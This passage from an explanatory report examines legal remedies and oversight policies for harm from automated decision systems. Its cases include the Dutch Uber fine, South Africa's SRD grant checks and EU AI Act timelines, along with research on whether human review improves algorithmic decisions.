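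These safeguards don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved, even if AI heavily influenced the outcome. An agency can therefore avoid them by adding a reviewer. The UK regulator says rubber-stamping a decision doesn't count as meaningful involvement, but proving that the review was nominal requires the reviewer's logs, which the agency holds.

### When an official signs the decision

Huq suggests that a much older rule could help in these cases. In 1976 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled on a dispute between the education secretary and Tameside council. The newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils in a hurry while teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought this unreasonable and ordered the council to drop the plan. He lost, partly because he had not found out whether the council could select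 pupils without the teachers' help.

The *Tameside* duty requires an official to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Huq argues that an official who relies substantially on an AI recommendation should have to inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. Under that requirement, an agency might be acting unlawfully if it relied on software to cut the benefits of people with irregular pay without ever having measured the software's error rate for them.

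This would suit slow harm better than Article 22C, because it would make a court look at what the agency knew about the whole system. An agency satisfies Article 22C if a conscientious official approves the £9 error every month, but it might still fail a duty to check where its rent figures come from.

This standard is hard for claimants to meet, however. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, so an agency with one mediocre accuracy test might pass. Huq notes that the legal scholar Paul Craig has questioned whether the standard is demanding enough for AI. Huq thinks it is, because facts about reliability become central to a rational decision once officials rely heavily on the software. This remains a proposal for the courts to consider. A claimant in England and Wales must also normally apply within three months of the decision, and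 a court that agrees with the claimant will usually only tell the agency to decide again.

### The Uber fine

*Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the board of EU data protection regulators (EDPB), describes the largest penalty so far for automated decisions. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, so they lost access to their work. If the ratings stayed low, the software deactivated the accounts permanently.

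The Dutch regulator found that this practice broke the ban on fully automated decisions and that Uber had not told drivers enough about it. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, gives the reasoning: no person took part in the decisions, and a driver with a blocked account can't earn money on the platform. Monique Verdier, the Dutch regulator's deputy chair, said a human being should have looked at these decisions first.

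Uber disputes both the facts and the amount of the fine. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it has never automated permanent deactivation. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

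Even if the number was the same in each of the five years, that would be only 630 drivers, or a fine of about €1.3 million per driver. But the 126 doesn't include drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud, who could be a much larger group. The regulator hasn't published a total. It didn't need one to find a breach, because Article 22 protects each driver, though the total does affect how large a fine is fair. The dispute over permanent deactivation should be easier to settle, since Uber's logs ought to show whether anyone opened a driver's file before the account closed.

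The regulator based the fine on Uber's turnover. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the fine is about 1.85% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2025, below the maximum of 4%. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final decision. Large fines of this kind are often reduced or overturned on appeal.

#### How long it took

The case began with 171 French drivers, who took their complaints to a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme.

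| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | The conduct begins |
| 2020 | The group complains to the French regulator |
| April 2021 | The Dutch regulator starts investigating, because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam |
| 2022 | The period covered by the case ends |
| December 2023 | First fine, €10 million, for not informing drivers properly |
| July 2024 | Second fine, €290 million, for sending drivers' data to the US |
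| August 2026 | Third fine, €825 million, for the automated decisions |

Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*, which covers the second fine, gives the start date of the investigation. The regulator dealt with the automated decisions last, more than five years after opening the investigation and about four years after the conduct had ended. A fine this late can deter other companies, but it can't have shortened the harm to these drivers. Uber may have stopped because of the investigation itself.

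The drivers also get nothing from the fine. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them get their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. The GDPR allows such claims, but each driver has to show that the breach caused a loss, such as the fares missed during a week's suspension. Uber could reply that a human reviewer would have suspended the same driver, which again raises the problem of estimating the probability of causation.

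### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

The South African case is about a whole scheme rather than the treatment of particular people. The government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. It now pays R370 (about $23) a month. In April 2022, new regulations required people to apply online and in many cases treated the result of an automated check as final, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

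The software looked for income in applicants' bank accounts and in government databases, and any deposit could count. Suppose that a woman's brother sends her R800 to buy medicine for their mother. The bank check counts the R800 as her income. She can't explain this to anyone, because she has to appeal online too. *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa, 2026) argues that without human review the checks can't capture how people in informal work live.

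The number of recipients fell from 16 million to 5.6 million in 2022, although the government had put the target group at about 18.3 million. A drop that large needs explaining, but wrongful refusals may not account for all of it, because the regulations also changed who qualified.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants went to court in July 2023. Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that they cite a 33% error rate in the databases and a 99% rejection rate on appeal, which they call a "massive red flag". The rejection rate could mean that nearly all refusals were right, but it could also arise if appeals simply repeat the check against the same records. Deciding a sample of the rejected appeals again, with fresh evidence from the applicants, would show which explanation is correct.

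The groups didn't need to settle that question or prove what happened to any one applicant. They had to show that the regulations unjustifiably limited a constitutional right. South African law lets organisations bring such a case in the public interest. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria agreed with the groups and declared several regulations invalid, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, reports that the court also ordered the government to accept applications in person, increase the grant progressively and raise the income limit with the cost of living.

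The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, it argued that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, while the judges questioned whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online (Damons 2026, *South Africa*). Paying R370 a month to all 18.3 million people in the original target group would cost about R81 billion a year, so a good part of the R139 billion must come from the higher payments and the higher income limit. The cost is a serious objection to a bigger grant but a much weaker one to fixing the checks, because letting people explain a bank deposit would cost far less.

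By 25 November, 40 months after the case began, the court had still not given judgment. An appeal normally suspends an order like this in South Africa, so people whom the checks wrongly exclude are still waiting. The case has also delayed the policy meant to replace the grant, because the Treasury insisted on seeing the judgment first. The government has extended the grant, which about 8 million people receive, until March 2028.

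### Claims over discrimination

Discrimination law is unusual in accepting group statistics as evidence. In many countries, a claimant can start by showing that a rule disadvantages older applicants as a group, and the employer then has to justify the rule. An investigator who can compare rejection rates by age may therefore have useful evidence before knowing why the software rejected any particular person.

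Sometimes software discriminates by a rule that is obvious once someone looks. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleged that software at iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. According to the commission's complaint, one applicant exposed the rule by reapplying with a later date of birth and getting an interview. Rana reports that the company settled the case, which involved more than 200 qualified applicants, for $365,000 in 2023. Most discrimination by software is harder to prove, as the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* are finding.

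This route does not help people affected by errors unrelated to a protected characteristic, such as the tenants with out-of-date rents, who have only their landlord in common.

### Liability for defective software

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue over harm from AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company was at fault, it would also have let the court presume that the fault caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

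A new Product Liability Directive has passed. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that anyone was careless.

Take the invented patient from the start, whom a hospital's software wrongly dropped from a list for follow-up scans. Under the directive, a claim against the supplier could go like this:

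1. The patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the consultant's letter requesting yearly scans.
2. The court can then order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results.
3. If the supplier refuses, the court presumes that the software was defective. It also does so if the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
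4. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
5. If the case is so technical that proof is still excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The supplier can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the tumour was already untreatable on the date of the missed scan.

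The time limits suit slow-onset harm fairly well. The patient has three years to sue, starting when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, but the limit is 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

But the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It leaves out purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A tenant who is £324 short or a driver who lost a month's fares can't use it. Someone who became clinically depressed because of false debt notices might have a claim for the illness, but not for the debt. They would first have to persuade a court that a wrong calculation makes software unsafe. The abandoned directive would have been more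 useful to such people, because it applied to any kind of loss that national law already covered.

Even for injuries, a claimant can sue only over a defect in the product. If the software worked properly but the hospital had set it up badly, the patient would need an ordinary negligence claim against the hospital.

### What the EU's AI Act will require

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, is meant to catch problems before anyone has to sue. It classifies as high-risk many systems that decide on benefits, credit, hiring, work and some insurance. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, and organisations that use them must appoint competent overseers and monitor how the systems perform.

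These duties were due to begin in August 2026. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. The current dates are:

| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Human oversight, record-keeping and monitoring by users, for high-risk uses such as benefits and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
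| Compliance for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Suppliers' monitoring after sale, and reports of serious incidents | 2 August 2026, but see below |

The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, doesn't postpone the articles on suppliers' monitoring and incident reports, so formally they already apply. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A regulator probably couldn't enforce a reporting duty before then. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans isn't due until 2 September 2027.

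The treatment of older systems is a bigger problem for slow harm. A private company's system that was in use before the deadline falls under these duties only if its design later changes significantly. Companies can also keep selling new copies of an unchanged model without coming under them. A lender could therefore use a 2026 credit model for a decade, with growing errors, and never be subject to the oversight rules.

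The Act also doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so the housing formula, and probably Robodebt, would fall outside it. It requires users to keep a system's logs for at least six months, which is far too short if a fault isn't discovered for three years.

#### Whether gradual harm is a "serious incident"

A supplier will have to report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and sooner in the worst cases. The definition, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), is an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

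The reporting duty does not require a sudden event. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* lists early detection of risks as one of the duty's purposes. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* says that, under the draft, an incident can include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy, so drift could qualify. A system that has been wrong in 3% of cases since its first day has had no drop to report, though its individual misclassifications might count.

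An official's signature doesn't necessarily break the chain of causation either. Jones Walker, another law firm, points out that the draft guidance covers indirect harm, such as when a wrong medical analysis leads a doctor to make a decision that hurts a patient. The guidance also covers "widespread infringements" that harm people in several member states, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft guidance on Article 73*.

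Slow harm may not produce an outcome that meets the definition. Hiring software that gradually disadvantages older applicants could meet it by breaching equality law. A small underpayment to each of 4,000 people probably wouldn't, because no one suffers serious harm to property and the definition doesn't require suppliers to add up small losses. The reporting deadline also starts only when someone becomes aware of the incident, which may take years when harm is slow, and suppliers who don't monitor results by group will have little to report.

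Another part of the Act may be more useful to an ombudsman or equality body. It lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights request documents from the national regulator, which can demand them from the supplier or the organisation using the system. These bodies may be able to obtain test results and logs that a rejected applicant would never see.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | Who can act | What they must prove | Fit with harm that has no single event |
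|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Affected people, groups acting for them, data protection regulators | Software alone made a decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Good if nobody reviewed the cases, since no error or loss has to be shown; weak if each effect is small |
| GDPR compensation | Affected people, sometimes as a group | A breach, a loss, and a link between them | Fair for lost earnings; poor if a human might have decided the same way |
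| UK Article 22C | Affected people, the ICO | A significant decision had no meaningful human involvement, and safeguards were missing | Good for unreviewed decisions; misses faults that a real reviewer repeats |
| UK duty to inquire | People with a sufficient interest, usually within three months | No reasonable authority would have relied on the system knowing so little about it | Potentially good, if courts extend the duty to the reliability of AI |
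| Constitutional challenge (South Africa) | Affected people, or organisations in the public interest | The rules unjustifiably limit a right | Very good, because the court examines the whole scheme; slow |
| Discrimination law | Affected people, equality bodies | Worse treatment because of a protected characteristic, or an unjustified disadvantage to a group | Good where records allow comparison by group; no help with other errors |
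| EU product liability | Injured people, against the manufacturer | A defect, damage and a causal link, with presumptions that can help | Good for slow injuries; excludes purely financial loss |
| EU AI Act | National regulators and the EU's AI Office; anyone can complain | A supplier or user broke a duty | Good on paper for monitoring, mostly from December 2027; many older private systems escape |

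## Choosing a remedy: human review, redesign or withdrawal

When an automated system has harmed people, the public or officials usually demand human review. The Dutch regulator said a person should have checked Uber's suspensions first, and an Australian senator wants aged-care officials to regain the power to override automated decisions. But reviewers help only if they can tell wrong decisions from right ones, and bad reviewers will also overturn some correct ones. An agency should find out whether a human check would help before it pays for one.

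### Staff who resisted wrong scores

Some of the best evidence for human review comes from an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016, the county gave staff on its child-protection hotline a tool that used a family's administrative records to score each report of abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. The score estimated how likely it was that officials would later remove a child from home or that someone would report the family again. Staff then decided whether to send an investigator, but they needed a supervisor's approval not to send one if the predicted risk of removal was 18 or more.

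A fault made some database searches return zeros, so the tool displayed the wrong score for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and compared them with what staff did. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the rest. If staff had relied only on the displayed score, the two rates would have been the same. The results of the investigations also supported these decisions, as the agency went on to provide services to more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

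Staff were worse at overriding scores that were too high than scores that were too low, so they protected children from the fault better than they protected families from needless investigations. When the tool wrongly marked an investigation as mandatory, staff still ordered one 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all cases it marked as mandatory.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff did well because they knew what the caller had said, could look up the original records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. Many reviewers have none of these advantages. Someone hired after a system's launch may never have worked without it. The study counts a score as wrong if it differs from the one the model should have produced. It therefore shows that staff can notice a technical fault, but they might not notice a flaw in the model itself.

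### Reviewers who make things worse

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, a restriction an agency can avoid by adding a token reviewer. Others call for staff to use their discretion, or for "meaningful" oversight, in which reviewers can override the software, understand it and weigh all the relevant information.

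Green argues that most research shows people can't do this reliably. London police thought facial recognition matches were correct three times as often as they really were. US judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. (Green acknowledges the Allegheny study as evidence on the other side.)

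It is also odd for an agency to buy software because it predicts better than the staff do, then ask the same staff to spot the software's mistakes, which is harder than making the original decision. The promise of a human check also makes it easier to approve a bad system.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people using AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone in cases where people were better than the AI, but where the AI was better, adding people made the results 0.54 worse than the AI's own.

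One team of researchers found both patterns using the same experimental design:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. Before recommending human review, an auditor can therefore test whether the agency's reviewers are more accurate than its software. The reviewers decide a sample of cases without seeing the software's answers, someone then establishes the right answers, and the auditor compares both sets of decisions with them.

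The overall pattern is the same with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, analysed 420 papers on generative AI in October. People using it did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, and many of the models are probably well behind current ones because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small human checks.

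### Why studies of officials disagree

Software has an advantage when officials are inconsistent. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI and judicial decisions, describes a model trained only to predict what judges would decide. It did better at reducing crime than the judges, presumably because it applied their usual reasoning more consistently. Narayanan cites a 2018 simulation in which an algorithm's bail decisions cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. But another study he cites found that 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they had information it lacked.

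*Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) compared officials with an algorithm in valuing properties for tax in Dakar, Senegal. In 47 randomly chosen neighbourhoods, officials set the values themselves. In another 47, an algorithm calculated them from satellite images and property features that officials had recorded. The study then compared the results with professional valuations of 2,289 properties. The algorithm's errors were 45% smaller than the officials', and those of a simpler version that used only location and built area were 56% smaller. The simpler version did better because officials had recorded some of the other features wrongly.

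Differences between the visiting officials explained 34% of the variation in valuation errors under the old method. In a separate test, officials valued the same photographed property 31% lower when told the owner was retired. But officials were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue the cheapest fifth of properties, and Knebelmann and colleagues suggest leaving these properties to officials if avoiding overvaluation is a priority. An agency that looked only at average accuracy might miss this difference and overtax some of the poorest owners every year.

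A different experiment in Senegal seems to contradict this one. Tax inspectors chose half of the country's annual audits and an algorithm chose the rest. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, found that the algorithm's audits detected 89% less evasion. (Another version of the study gives 47%, which is still a clear win for the inspectors.)

The two results are compatible because the staff's knowledge and the data behind the algorithm differed between the two cases. The officials in Dakar knew little about the prices of expensive property, while the algorithm had been trained on 4,916 professional valuations. The audit inspectors were highly skilled, but the algorithm's designers had no data on who was evading tax, so they built something closer to a checklist of warning signs.

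Managers can also have information about their staff that an algorithm lacks. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) found that when Peru's environmental enforcement agency let an algorithm assign cases to analysts, the share finished on time fell by five percentage points. Simply giving each case a suggested completion date raised that share by about four points.

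#### Child protection since 2025

Recent field experiments in US child protection support keeping people in charge. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly chose which of 4,681 cases came with a risk score. Teams could consult the score or ignore it. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose cases had a score, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

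The tool predicted risk from a family's history. The teams could also consider whether a visit would help, and they didn't investigate only the highest-scoring cases. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They had to estimate this because letting the algorithm decide alone was neither legal nor practical.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports similar results from 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score directed more foster care and services to the children at highest predicted risk, and fewer reports of maltreatment followed.

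In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read transcripts of child welfare teams in Douglas County, Colorado, discussing 207 reports, some of which came with a risk score. They found only two decisions that a score had changed. The teams had instructions to open the score after their initial discussion, and when they disagreed with it they usually explained it away. Showing the score last protects against automation bias, but it may also lead teams to dismiss a useful warning.

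These experiments gave software to people who were already making the decisions. An agency whose software decides alone needs to know whether adding people would help. The child-protection results suggest that it can when reviewers have information the software lacks, the authority to act on it and enough time. The Douglas County teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, so the same benefit can't be assumed for a reviewer who has 20 seconds and a summary.

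An agency can also test whether its reviewers judge cases independently of the model's score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee and Alvero, 2026) uses a college admissions experiment to study how experts respond when the score they see depends arbitrarily on which model produced it. An agency could do the same by picking cases on which two equally good models disagree and showing each reviewer one of the two scores at random. If the decisions follow whichever score was shown, the reviewers are adding little.

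### Which decisions to review

Suppose that human review would help, but the agency can't afford to review everything. It makes 20,000 decisions a week, of which 200 are wrong. A review costs $15 and catches 60% of errors. The table compares five policies. (All the figures are invented.)

| What people review each week | Errors among them | Cost | Errors corrected | Cost per correction | Errors left |
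|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 decisions | 200 | $300,000 | 120 | $2,500 | 80 |
| All 4,000 refusals and cuts | 120 | $60,000 | 72 | $833 | 128 |
| The riskiest 1,000 | 80 | $15,000 | 48 | $313 | 152 |
| A random 1,000 | 10 | $15,000 | 6 | $2,500 | 194 |
| 100 that people ask about | 10 | $1,500 | 6 | $250 | 194 |

Review on request has the lowest cost per correction but leaves almost all the errors in place, so an agency should also consider what additional corrections would cost. Expanding review from the riskiest 1,000 decisions to all 20,000 adds $285,000 and corrects 72 more errors, at about $3,960 each. That is worth paying if an error costs the affected person $5,000, but not if it costs them $1,000.

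The table also assumes that reviewers never change a correct decision. Suppose they wrongly change one in 200 correct decisions. If they review everything, they correct 120 errors and create 99 new ones, so each net error removed costs about $14,300. If they review only the riskiest 1,000, they create about five new errors, and the cost rises from $313 to about $346. This is a strong reason to target review, especially when reviewers are no better than the software.

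Targeting works only if the agency can tell which cases are risky. The UK's ranking of Carer's Allowance alerts seems to have done little. If a ranking is no better than chance, the 1,000 cases ranked riskiest would cost as much to correct as a random 1,000. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) note that the US Social Security Administration uses AI to help flag possible errors in disability decisions. An agency that does this should also check a sample of the cases that the software doesn't flag.

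Reviewing every refusal or cut is often the fairest policy for life-changing decisions. But it wouldn't have helped the tenants with out-of-date rents, because each month the software recorded an award for each of them rather than a refusal or cut.

### Changing the system instead

If 80 of the 200 weekly errors come from one fault, such as misreading irregular pay, reviewing those cases costs $15,000 a week and still leaves 32 people with the wrong result. A repair that costs $200,000 would pay for itself in 14 weeks and correct all 80. An agency should usually pay for review only while it is making the repair or when no repair can correct the errors.

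Simplifying a rule can be a good remedy. The Dakar version with two inputs did better than the more elaborate one because it gave officials fewer chances to enter something wrong. It also used less information about unusual properties, so an agency that simplifies a rule should check how the change affects people in unusual circumstances.

Another option is to leave the decision with a person and give the software a narrower job. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that helps people check whether a debt claim meets the requirements for a judgment against someone who hasn't responded. With the tool, reviewers made 62% fewer mistakes about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address, and they generally worked faster. The experiment wasn't run in working courts, but when a tool checks a document against a requirement, people can easily verify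 whether it is right.

Where reviewers can override the software, the agency should ask them for reasons whether they agree or disagree with it, and later check whose overrides were right. If one reviewer in ten consistently improves on the software, as with the judges, the agency could send those reviewers the hardest cases and find out what they are noticing.

#### Paying people until someone has looked

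An agency can also keep paying a benefit until a person has reviewed the decision to stop it. This prevents harm even when the review is slow, but it means paying some people who aren't entitled to the money. If a share *p* of the decisions to stop are wrong, and everyone affected gets the same amount, then:

cost per rightful dollar protected = (1 − p) ÷ p

If 5% of the decisions are wrong, the agency pays $19 to people who aren't entitled to it for every $1 it protects for people who are. If 44% are wrong, as in the MiDAS cases that investigators had handled, it pays $1.27. If 85% are wrong, the rate found for decisions made by the computer alone, it pays 18 cents.

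Even $19 might be worth spending if a missed payment would lead to an eviction, though a faster review would protect the same people for less. The agency must also say in advance whether it will reclaim the money from people who lose. If it will, cautious claimants may turn down the payments because they fear ending up in debt.

#### Withdrawing the system

Withdrawal is the right remedy when the law doesn't allow the decisions, or when the system does worse than what it replaced and nobody can fix it. Green similarly argues that if an agency trusts its software so little that staff must constantly override it, the agency should improve the software or stop using it.

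Withdrawing an automated system all at once can also cause harm. Deciding 20,000 cases a week by hand, at 20 minutes each, would take about 180 full-time staff, and people would wait for their money while the agency hired those staff. A better first step is often to stop the software from refusing claims, cutting payments or imposing penalties, while it keeps making payments. Australia did something similar when it paused benefit cancellations in July 2024.

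### Fairness beyond the algorithm

When an agency finds a disparity between groups, Narayanan thinks adjusting the model until the numbers look equal is often a category error, because fairness belongs to the whole process of making decisions. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, even though both groups saw similar increases in release within any one county. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban ones, so adjusting the scores to remove a bias would not have addressed the cause.

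Narayanan also points out that agencies have been more willing to fix statistical disparities than to provide explanations and appeals. Appeals need people, and agencies often buy the software to employ fewer of them. He describes suppliers who promise full automation and then, when errors appear, point to small print requiring a person to make the final decision.

His approach widens the choice of remedies. An agency with a fixed budget might help more people by relaxing its eligibility rules than by paying for a more accurate model to find the neediest. But changing a model can still help, as it did when researchers trained hospital risk models to predict illness instead of cost.

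### Approval before use

Green proposes making the institution, rather than the reviewer, the main safeguard. Before using an algorithm for an important decision, an agency would have to publish a written case for it and get public approval.

The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable, since some uses, such as police facial recognition, may be wrong however accurate they become. It would then ask how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little judgement and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, software can largely make it. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide without it. In cases between these two, people should decide without the algorithm unless tests show that it helps them.

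By this standard, software could calculate a housing supplement if the agency kept its rent data up to date, but it would be a poor choice for deciding whether someone who arrived late for an appointment deserves to lose a month's income.

If the plan relies on human oversight, the agency would have to show that the oversight works. Green suggests testing it first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would do the job. An elected body could approve the plan, as Cambridge, Massachusetts, has required its council to do for surveillance technology since 2018. National agencies could publish their plans, invite comments and respond to them.

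The obvious objections to tests and hearings are cost and delay. If an agency's clerks get 400 decisions a week wrong and new software would get 200 wrong, spending a year on the process would mean 10,400 extra wrong decisions. Green would limit the process to high-stakes uses, and an agency could shorten it by running a small pilot alongside the clerks. The delay is also easier to justify when nobody knows whether the software is better, as with Robodebt.

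Laboratory tests may also mislead. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people recruited from online work platforms tended to benefit less from AI than other participants did, so a test on them could underrate a useful system. Public approval is a weak test too, because most voters will never need a carer's benefit and could approve a system that treats carers badly.

These objections don't refute Green's strongest point, which is that an agency should have to produce evidence if it says human oversight will make its system safe. None of the policies Green surveyed required agencies to test this claim before launch. Green would also require continued monitoring, because a test before launch can't detect a fault that begins three years later.

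### Rules for stopping

Monitoring helps only if someone acts on it. Once a system is saving money, its managers have reasons to explain away each bad result, so the agency should decide before launch what would make it stop. For the agency with 20,000 weekly decisions, the rules might be:

- If a lawyer or tribunal doubts that a type of decision is lawful, and nobody settles the question within 30 days, the software stops making that type of decision.
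- If the repeat-decision sample raises an alarm and staff can't explain it within two weeks, the software stops refusing and cutting payments.
- If nobody has checked the sample for four weeks, the same thing happens.
- Only someone outside the team that runs the system can restart it.

Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, the department took almost ten months to pause the unlawful cancellations. The 30-day rule would have stopped them much sooner and prevented roughly 300 of the 985.

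The rule about unchecked samples matters because an agency under pressure may cut monitoring before anything else. Rules like these will sometimes stop a system that is working properly. That is tolerable if payments continue and refusals wait a few days for a person to review them, but much less so if nobody gets paid.

### Repairing past cases

Stopping or correcting a system helps future applicants but doesn't repay the people already harmed. Agencies often require those people to apply for repayment, which favours those who know that something went wrong and still have the paperwork. If the housing agency asked its 4,000 underpaid tenants to apply and a quarter did, it would repay £324,000 and keep the £972,000 it owes the others.

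The agency already has what it needs to do better:

1. Search the log for everyone the fault could have reached, including people who have since left the scheme or died.
2. Get the correct rents from the landlord and recalculate all 144,000 monthly payments by computer.
3. Have people check a random sample of the new results by hand.
4. Pay each tenant the difference with interest, and send a letter that explains the mistake and how to challenge the new figure.

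Some recalculations will show that the agency paid too much. When the mistake was its own, the agency should normally write off the overpayment, because otherwise the remedy would create new, unexpected debts.

When records are missing, the agency can give people the benefit of the doubt and pay some who lost nothing, as the Dutch government may have done on a large scale, or it can demand old payslips and refuse people who lost money but threw theirs away. For small sums, it is usually cheaper to pay without investigating. Suppose that three quarters of the tenants with missing records lost £324 each and that investigating one case costs £200. Investigating would save an average of £81 per case in unnecessary payments, less than half of what it costs.

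Automatic repayment can't cover every loss, because the agency's records don't show what happened after the money failed to arrive. A tenant who paid £150 in bank charges because of the shortfall would still have to claim them. The agency can make that easier by accepting fault for the underpayment in its letter, so that the tenant has to prove only the charges and that the missing money caused them.
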